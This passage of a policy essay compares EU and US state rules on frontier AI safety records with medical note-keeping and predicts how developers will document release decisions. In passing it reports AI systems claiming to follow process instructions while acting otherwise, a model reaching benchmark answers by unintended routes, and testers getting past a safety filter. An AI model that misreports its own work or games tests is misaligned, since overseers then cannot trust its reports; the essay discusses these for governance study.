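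Measure 10.1 also calls for records of key decisions without mentioning the reasons for them. It requires justifications only when a company relies on a particular practice or method to show that it followed the Code. A company must keep its descriptions of evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. That rule comes before the list that includes key decisions, so it is unclear whether the rule covers those decisions.

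The drafters did recognize the danger of reconstructing events from memory. In a recital on serious incidents, they warn that the relevant information is often scattered and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, and they conclude that companies need to keep track of it beforehand. The same argument applies to release decisions, which staff may discuss in chat messages and in meetings without minutes.

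### Three US state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Its main requirements for developers are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York and Illinois have adopted much of the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because the developers they cover operate in those states and nationwide.

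All three impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They concern "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

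| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail," how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Published report on each new model | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
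| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The framework describes the developer's general procedures, such as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The report on each new model, which the laws call a transparency report, gives basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

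None of the three laws requires a developer to say why it released a model. A reader can sometimes infer the reason, for instance if the framework sets a clear threshold and the model's score is far below it. When the score is close to the threshold or the developer relied on judgment, the reader has to guess, and an explanation would be most useful.

The laws do require developers to give reasons elsewhere. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. A developer that redacts a published document must, where possible, describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, and it must keep the full text for five years. In New York and Illinois, a developer reporting an incident must say why it qualifies as one. A reader may therefore learn why a developer redacted a paragraph about its tests, but not why it thought the tests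 were good enough.

New York could close this gap without another statute. Its act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A requirement to explain each release decision seems to fit that description.

The table below classifies the main duties by what they ask for.

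| Duty | Material | Main reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justification, failure conditions and account of the decision (EU) | Reasons | AI Office |
| Evaluation results and methods (EU) | Items, with explanations of uncertainty | AI Office |
| Random samples from evaluations (EU) | Raw evidence | AI Office |
| Key decisions (EU) | Items | AI Office, on request |
| Serious incident report (EU) | Items and an analysis of causes | AI Office and national authorities |
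| Safety framework (states) | Items | Public |
| Report on a new model (states) | Items | Public |
| Change to the framework (states) | The reason for the change | Public |
| Critical incident report (states) | Items, with a brief reason why it qualifies | State officials |
| Audit report (Illinois) | Items, with reasons for any material departure from the rules | Public and state officials, after redaction |

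The required depth of incident reports varies widely. New York and Illinois require a "short and plain statement" within three days. The EU Code requires an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must trace the chain of events and include a root cause analysis covering any safeguards that failed. The Code requires a fuller explanation after harm has occurred than any of the states requires before a release.

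### Objections from staff

Neither the EU Code nor the text of the state laws requires developers to record disagreement in their release documents. Measure 8.3 of the Code calls for signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and lists possible signs of one, such as staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and actively using internal reporting channels. A company could show the AI Office all of these signs without mentioning any objections in its Model Report.

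Illinois comes closer. From 2027, large developers must give certain employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee who reports a concern gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter, except for reports that accuse them. These rules should produce a dated record of serious objections.

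But the process is only for employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also believe in good faith that the company is breaking the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. A tester who merely thinks an evaluation was too short may not qualify. Even if she does, nobody has to attach her report to the release record.

California's SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but legislators removed contractors from those protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The amended New York act has no section on whistleblowers. In a statement published with the EU Code, the chairs who led its drafting cited the limits of existing protections and urged the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel.

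### One release under the different rules

Suppose a developer runs 400 tests to see whether a new model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The model gives useful help in four of them. The overall score stays below the developer's threshold, and a filter blocks most such requests. One tester complains in a chat message that the tests ended too early and asks for two more weeks. The developer releases the model on schedule because a competitor is about to launch.

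The written justification cites the low score and the filter. Both are real and respectable grounds for a release, like the clear chest in the case of the broken X-ray machine.

| What happened | EU Model Report | State transparency report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score was below the threshold | Required, with the method | Required in summary |
| Four tests produced useful help | Required if it matters to understanding the risk. Five random samples would have about a 5% chance of including one of the four | A summary could leave it out |
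| A tester wanted two more weeks | Not specifically required | Not required |
| The competitor's launch settled the date | Arguably part of how the company decided | Not required |

Measure 7.2 is the most likely to reveal the competitor's launch, because an honest account of the decision would mention it. But the only influence the measure specifically names is outside input, and a company could try to satisfy the measure by giving a committee's name and the date it met. The AI Office would have grounds to ask for more, because the Code's glossary says that "including" introduces a minimum. An official would first need a reason to suspect that the account was incomplete.

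The samples and the outside evaluators' reports would not help much with this. They can contradict a false claim about the model, but they contain nothing about the competitor. An official would have to read the company's messages or interview the people who made the decision.

### What a system card has to contain

All three states let developers put the required information about a new model in a larger document, such as a system card. A card can therefore contain both legally required information and material the developer chose to add.

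A large developer could meet the state requirements with a brief record of the basic facts and a summary of each risk assessment. It would not need to publish any of the model's answers, the conditions that would change its mind or the arguments against release. California and Illinois encourage developers to match or exceed industry best practice, but don't require it.

A card may be longer because it contains more tests, repeated text or a fuller explanation, and its page count doesn't show which. To learn the reasons for a release, a reader needs the passage that connects the test results to that decision. In the invented case, the passage would have to explain why four useful answers in 400 tests were acceptable and why two more weeks of testing would not have been worth the delay, and a hundred pages of scores could fail to explain either.

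The state laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A developer might break this rule by publishing a reason for a decision that wasn't its real reason, though a prosecutor would need to show what the real reason was. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added that exception while considering SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

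The ban may discourage some fabrications, but it also gives a cautious lawyer an argument for leaving reasons out. The attorney general can challenge any explanation a developer gives for its decision, so a developer that publishes only the required summaries complies while offering less to challenge. Doctors sometimes make a similar calculation when they leave their doubts out of a note, although the malpractice insurer's data suggest that missing reasoning tends to hurt them. AI developers have no comparable record of cases from which to judge whether leaving reasons out is safer.

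The version EU signatories publish can also contain less reasoning than the one officials read. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure does not mention the justification, the failure conditions or the account of the decision, so a company could give all three to the AI Office and leave them out of its system card.

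### Who can read the fuller records

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must treat the contents as confidential. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen or how testers got past a filter could help an attacker.

The states keep other records from the public. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The California Legislature's summary of SB 53 lists these assessments, incident reports and employees' reports as exempt from the state's public records law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public.

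New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. (Illinois' exemption for employees' reports refers to Section 30 of the act, which has nothing to do with them. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20, so this is presumably a drafting mistake.)

These exemptions are weaker than the privilege that protects hospital peer review. They stop the public from getting the document from a state agency, but they include no provision letting a developer withhold its own copy from someone suing it. The New York and Illinois acts don't let injured people sue for violations of the acts, but both leave duties under other laws in place. A person harmed by a model could bring an ordinary negligence case and ask for the developer's internal assessments.

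Staff who write those assessments may therefore expect officials to keep them confidential but still worry about a lawsuit. Signatories to the EU Code recognize that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing," which offers a little reassurance but doesn't stop a court from using the report.

### Outside audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that had a section on audits, and SB 53 left that section out. Broadband Breakfast reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks audits could return under the next governor.

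From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see the full versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on company premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

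An auditor can check a system card against the developer's records, as researchers checked clinical notes against recordings. If the invented developer had written that its model never gave useful help with a pathogen, an auditor who saw the test logs could find the four answers that did. The auditor might also find the tester's message, if the developer supplied it.

But the auditor's task is to decide whether the developer substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, and not whether releasing the model was wise. If a framework requires a committee to record its reasons and any objections before each release, the auditor can check that it did, but a developer whose framework doesn't require reasons breaks no rule by leaving them out.

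The audit report must explain any material departure from the rules and the reasons for it. If a developer skipped a promised test, its reasons would be on record, although it might give them to the auditor months after the decision. The EU Code similarly requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and list any failures to follow them, with reasons.

The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and keeps the full version until five years after the model is withdrawn. State officials can ask for access, but the act lets the developer redact the version they see. Any unredacted copies that officials hold are exempt from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, though the act doesn't explain how.

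In September 2026, California passed two laws on who may carry out AI audits, but neither requires developers to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors whose work covers compliance with state law will have to register from 2029, avoid conflicts of interest and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The governor then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies, where they might see decisions as staff made them.

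Under one of the new laws, an audit can help reduce a developer's liability for harm, according to Mondaq. This gives developers a reason to bring in outside auditors, but also a reason to prefer an audit that will look good in court.

### Penalties and enforcement

Legislators in California and New York reduced the maximum penalties while negotiating the final texts. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York made the same cut for a first violation and lowered its maximum for later ones to $3 million, a tenth of the original figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

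A $1 million penalty alone is unlikely to decide whether a company delays a major release, because it is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Several violations could cost more, and the publicity might matter more than the money.

The penalties apply to missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the attorney general sue for these penalties, and Illinois has the same restriction.

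Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks gives those frameworks legal force, but it also rewards vague drafting. If a developer promises "at least 20 days of testing before every release", anyone can prove a violation, which probably isn't true of a promise of "appropriate testing". New York's requirement to describe procedures in detail should limit this vagueness, but the office that applies the act would have to decide how much detail is enough.

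No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public by December 2026, near the end of the law's first year. This is weak evidence that developers complied, because the attorney general could be investigating in private, and officials may not know what a transparency report has left out. New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their acts. President Trump's December 2025 executive order also discourages states from regulating AI, and Broadband Breakfast describes his administration's push for a uniform national policy as a threat to SB 53.

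California is considering stricter rules. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on November 18 the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. SB 53 remains the law in the meantime.

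## What the medical cases predict, and where the comparison fails

The rules for AI safety records are too recent for anyone to know how developers will write under them. Clinicians have written records partly for auditors and courts for decades, so medicine offers some basis for prediction.

### How the cases compare

Four features seem to explain much of what went wrong in clinical notes: what the writer gains, who reads the record, how easy it is to add text, and whether anyone can check the record. This list is an inference, since no study has tested the four together.

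| Record | What the writer gains | Main readers | Cost of adding text | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US office note before 2021 | A higher fee for more items | Next clinician, insurer | Very low with a template | Almost nobody, since insurers usually see only the note |
| Note written with a lawsuit in mind | Protection from blame | Next clinician, perhaps a court | Very low with a template | An opposing lawyer, years later |
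| Confidential hospital review | Lessons, with less legal risk | The committee | High, because people have to meet and talk | Colleagues who know the case |
| AI scribe's note | Time, and sometimes a higher fee | Next clinician, insurer | Almost nothing | Anyone with the recording, if the clinic keeps it |
| EU Model Report | Compliance with the AI Act | AI Office | Low for old text, high for new tests | AI Office and outside evaluators |
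| Public system card | Compliance with state law, and reputation | Customers, critics, competitors | Low for old text, high for new tests | Outsiders can test the released model |

An AI safety record's claims about what the model can do are easier to check than old office notes, but the developer's decision is harder to check. Samadi points out in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that a public reader may be unable to inspect a developer's internal deliberations or the standard it used to judge a safeguard adequate.

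### Published arguments about AI safety paperwork

Several authors have warned that AI safety paperwork could become an empty exercise, though they draw mainly on engineering and industrial accidents. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count model auditing and documentation among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that developers adopt without asking how these practices make anyone safer.

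Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety," meaning a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry has had them since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) worry that AI developers could end up with paper safety too, because most proposals for AI safety cases justify a finished model at the point of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want developers to begin the safety case before training and keep revising it until they retire the model.

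Greenblatt's more basic objection, in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, is that writing a safety case would distort researchers' judgment, because their job would be to argue that the model is safe. He thinks the pressure would be worse because a company that couldn't make a good case would very likely carry on anyway. He prefers a risk report, reviewed by outside experts, that collects incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and the strongest arguments on both sides.

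One objection to Greenblatt's proposal is that developers should have to show that a model is safe, because they can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it, and a report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects a focus on safety cases to produce mostly bad ones. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who write about safety cases in engineering generally, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, so the two sides may disagree less than it first appears.

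Other authors want more documentation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that documents governing AI systems should meet completeness requirements like those for aviation software. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose comprehensive safety documentation because outsiders currently struggle to verify developers' claims or establish who is liable for harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) favors safety cases partly because they are flexible enough for rapidly changing models.

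The medical evidence partly supports both sides. Doctors recorded facts they had been leaving out once they had a visible field for them, so completeness requirements would probably make AI records more complete, though those records could still be false. But there is little evidence that any of the medical fixes got doctors to explain more of their reasoning.

The five predictions below are inferences from the medical evidence. Nobody has yet tested them on AI safety records.

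### Records will grow where readers count items

When a reader checks a record against a list of items, leaving one out is risky and adding one takes little effort. Under the old billing rules, notes for better-paid visits at one hospital were 27.9% longer, but this is moderate evidence at best that the rules lengthened notes, because sicker patients also need longer notes.

AI developers don't earn a fee for each item they document, but critics notice what they leave out. Fortune (2025) reports that an AI governance expert called Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager," and that OpenAI faced criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 with no system card. Readers of long documents ask for additions too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first Risk Report, proposes that future reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered." The request is reasonable, since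 such a section would expose omissions, but the first report was already 104 pages long.

Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models ran to 124 pages, according to Samadi (2026) in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. Its card for Opus 4.7 ran to 232, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Two cards are too few to show a trend, and the longer one may report more tests. Samadi warns that length "can create its own opacity." He compared eight release documents on whether an outsider could trace a test result to a threshold, a safeguard and a decision.

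New York's new office may add items to the reports that developers publish, and that could test this prediction. If the sections on those items then grow no faster than the rest, the prediction is wrong.

### False entries will gather where no decision depends on them

People take more care over information they need. In one small study, 48% of emergency residents' examination entries lacked support when the examination wasn't relevant to the patient's complaint, compared with 7% when it was. Nobody has validated the study's measure of relevance.

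The equivalent in an AI safety record might be a line stating that all staff have read the safety framework, when the release depended on tests with pathogens. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim* describes a similar weakness in payment card security, where an assessor may check that a control exists without checking that it works. It cites a 2018 report by Verizon, which found that none of the organizations whose card breaches it had investigated since 2010 fully complied with the security standard when they were breached, even though they had passed their assessments. Some may have stopped complying after passing, so the assessments were not necessarily wrong.

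Of the five predictions, this one is the most likely to fail for AI, and its failure would be bad news. A doctor gains little by inventing a finding about the patient's main complaint and may mislead herself, but a developer that wants to launch gains most from a flattering entry in the section that decides the launch.

Kroll and colleagues describe something like this at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates threatened its bonds. It responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and failed when depositors withdrew their money.

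An auditor could test the prediction by comparing a random sample of statements from every part of a safety record with the developer's logs. The prediction fails if statements that mattered to the release lack support in the logs as often as the others.

### Copied justifications will outlast their conditions

Copied text goes out of date when the facts change. In one intensive care unit, notes with a larger share of copied text had more outdated statements, though the correlation was weak and only one reviewer checked the notes.

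Developers can have good reasons to rely on an earlier assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Anthropic likewise released Opus 4.7 on the grounds that it was "not substantially different" from Opus 4.6 on the main risks. Unlike pasted text, these comparisons between models save readers a lot of repetition.

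Small differences can add up over several comparisons. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 20% on a dangerous task and treats a rise of up to four percentage points as insubstantial. Its first model scores 10%, and the next three score 14%, 18% and 22%. Each rise counts as insubstantial, but the last model is over the limit. The developer can avoid this by comparing every model with the limit.

A justification can also fail because the setting has changed. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots weren't told about, and fatal crashes followed.

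The European Commission's Code contains some protection. A company that treats its model as at least as safe as a "safe reference model" must justify how the two models meet the Code's criteria. It must also update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

Even restating a sentence can change its meaning. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card repeated a commitment from the Opus 4.5 card but applied it to "all future models" above a certain capability, when the original covered only "frontier models." Anthropic (2026) corrected the wording in the card's changelog. Someone noticed the error within days, probably sooner than most copied errors in a patient's file are found.

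Auditors could track reused justifications across several releases. If developers promptly revised each one whenever a condition it depended on changed, the medical comparison would be misleading on this point.

### Doubts and dissent will leave the record

A person who expects a hostile reader to see a record has a reason to voice doubts somewhere else. Hospitals created confidential review committees for this reason, and many clinicians say that fear of lawsuits affects what they write. But nobody has measured how much candor has moved out of clinical notes, so the medical evidence for this prediction is weak.

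The advice that lawyers give AI companies provides more direct evidence. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke call red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) essential, but warn that the records it creates could help someone who sues the company. They recommend separating legal testing from ordinary business testing and having lawyers direct the legal part, so that attorney-client privilege may protect it. They also advise showing the results to as few employees as possible. In their view, the safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing from this testing, or only a minimal, high-level account.

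The advice has limits. Eichen and colleagues acknowledge that no court had ruled on whether privilege covers AI red teaming, and that opposing lawyers could still question employees about the facts they had learned. A company also can't use this approach to avoid a legally required report, but it could write that report from the business testing and keep the franker discussion with its lawyers.

Other pressures also discourage candor. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that plaintiffs and regulators can compare a company's compliance records with its marketing and investor filings. A company could make these documents agree by removing doubts from all of them. Fortune suggests that Anthropic's openness about Claude Opus 4's disturbing behavior could make other companies less forthcoming, for fear of a similar backlash.

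*Beyond Training* (2026) reports Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to follow aviation by separating AI incident reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. That would weaken the motive to stay silent about incidents. Medicine has tried something similar, but there is still no good evidence that legal protection makes doctors more candid.

To test the prediction, an auditor could interview staff confidentially after a release and ask what serious objections they had raised. The prediction would be wrong if nearly all of those objections appeared in the release record.

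### Records will stay long after a rule ends

Organizations build rules into templates and habits, which can stay in use after the rules end. The average US outpatient note was longer two years after the 2021 billing reform than before it, though researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Notes did get shorter at Geisinger, which rewrote its template.

A developer that writes each system card from scratch could therefore drop an unnecessary section at once, while one that starts from the previous card would probably keep it. This prediction would fail if Congress overrode the state laws and developers then removed, within a release or two, the sections that only those laws had required. Sections that the EU still required wouldn't test the prediction.

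### Where the comparison fails

A doctor writes many notes a day and needs templates to get through them. A developer releases far fewer models and can assign a team to each safety record. The developer should therefore make fewer careless false entries and have more time for explanation, although this advantage shrinks as releases speed up. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months after Opus 4.5.

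Release decisions also involve a group, whereas a medical note usually records one doctor's judgment. For Opus 4.6, thezvi describes one team evaluating certain capabilities and another critiquing its work. The results then went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive made the decision. Each step can leave a document, so an auditor has more to compare. But the group may not share a single reason for its decision. Three people can approve a release for three different reasons, then sign a document that gives a fourth because none of them objects to it.

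The predictions about length are weaker for AI because AI laws don't pay developers by the item, the way the old billing rules paid doctors. A developer mainly needs to cover everything the rules require, so its record might stop growing once it does, though critics could still push the developer to add more.

Probably the most important difference is that a developer can often rerun a test on the same version of a model, whereas a doctor can't examine a patient's abdomen as it was last March. After publishing its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic found 11 answers on a web-browsing test that the model had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still got eight of the 11 right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

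This makes false test results riskier for a developer than false examination findings are for a doctor, particularly if outsiders can repeat the tests, which requires the right version of the model and enough detail about the original setup. But outsiders can't repeat the meeting where the company decided the score was good enough, so repeat testing does little about missing or misleading reasons for that decision.

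Experts also disagree about what the tests should measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical research and aviation as models for regulation, but concedes that this question is more contested for AI than for a clinical trial or an aircraft. It also notes that AI capabilities change quickly, so what an audit before release must assess keeps changing. Fast change should make copied justifications go out of date sooner. Disagreement about the tests could make records longer, because developers would have more limitations to explain, and some of that added length would be useful.

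Finally, developers may let AI systems draft their safety records, as clinics let scribes draft notes. Writing would then take almost no effort, which strengthens the predictions about length and copying. A model that drafts from test logs and meeting notes could also add a plausible reason that nobody had, like the scribe who added "because" to the sentence about the X-ray earlier. The danger would be greater if the model had run the tests itself. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that AI systems claim to follow instructions about process at least 90% of the time, but their behavior doesn't match. The paper recommends auditing what the systems do, as flight recorders make possible for pilots.

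AI could also make records more accurate. A developer could have a second system compare every statement in a draft with the logs, a job too tedious for most people to do well. That would help catch false entries, but the logs would contain the reasons for a release only if somebody had recorded them.

### One release decision in two versions

The invented developer from the previous section released its model on schedule because a competitor was about to launch. The model had given useful help in 4 of 400 pathogen tests, and a tester wanted two more weeks. Suppose the company's limit for useful help was 2% of tests. It might record the decision on a form like this:

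| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessed | Biological weapons |
| Testing complete? | Yes |
| Result | Below limit |
| Safeguards | Filter active |
| Outside evaluator consulted? | Yes |
| Staff concerns | Reviewed |
| Remaining risk | Acceptable |
| Approved by | Release committee |

Every field is filled in and every entry could be true. An auditor can learn from the form which risk the company considered and who approved the release. She can ask for the test logs, but nothing on the form indicates that the result needs a closer look or that anyone disagreed.

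The company could instead have written a short record on the day of the decision:

> On March 3, we decided to release the model on March 10. The deciding reason was that it gave useful help in 4 of 400 pathogen tests, which is below our 2% limit. When we resent those four requests with the filter on, the filter blocked three. The strongest objection is that we tested for only ten days, and someone with more time might get help more often. The lead tester dissented and asked for two more weeks, but the committee voted 4 to 1 against waiting. We will withdraw the model if it gives useful help in more than 2% of tests when we repeat them in April, or if someone publishes a reliable way around the filter.

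The auditor can now check several claims by counting the useful answers in the logs, sending the four requests again, talking to the lead tester and finding out in April whether the company repeated the tests. The file's history should show whether somebody wrote the record on March 3.

She can also calculate a confidence interval, which the form doesn't allow. Four in 400 is 1%, but if the tests were independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The true rate could be above the company's limit, so the tester had a point. "Below limit" on the form is accurate but doesn't show this uncertainty.

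The short record has weaknesses of its own. It covers only one risk, so a reader can't tell whether the company also considered cyberattacks. A form with a row for each risk would show that. The committee chose which objection to call the strongest, and it may have left out a more embarrassing one. Once staff have written 20 of these records, "testing could always go on longer" may become a stock phrase. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the group treated it as a procedural exercise.

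Recording an objection also doesn't mean anyone will act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. An honest record of the launch decision would have included their warnings, but NASA could still have launched.

Most importantly, the short record leaves out the competitor. Like the doctor with the broken X-ray machine, the company has given a respectable reason for its decision, but that reason doesn't explain why the committee refused to wait two weeks.

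The auditor's best chance of finding this out may be to interview the committee members separately, before any of them rereads the record, and ask what would have happened if the competitor had announced a delay. They might all repeat the official reason, but five people are less likely than one doctor to remember only what they wrote down.
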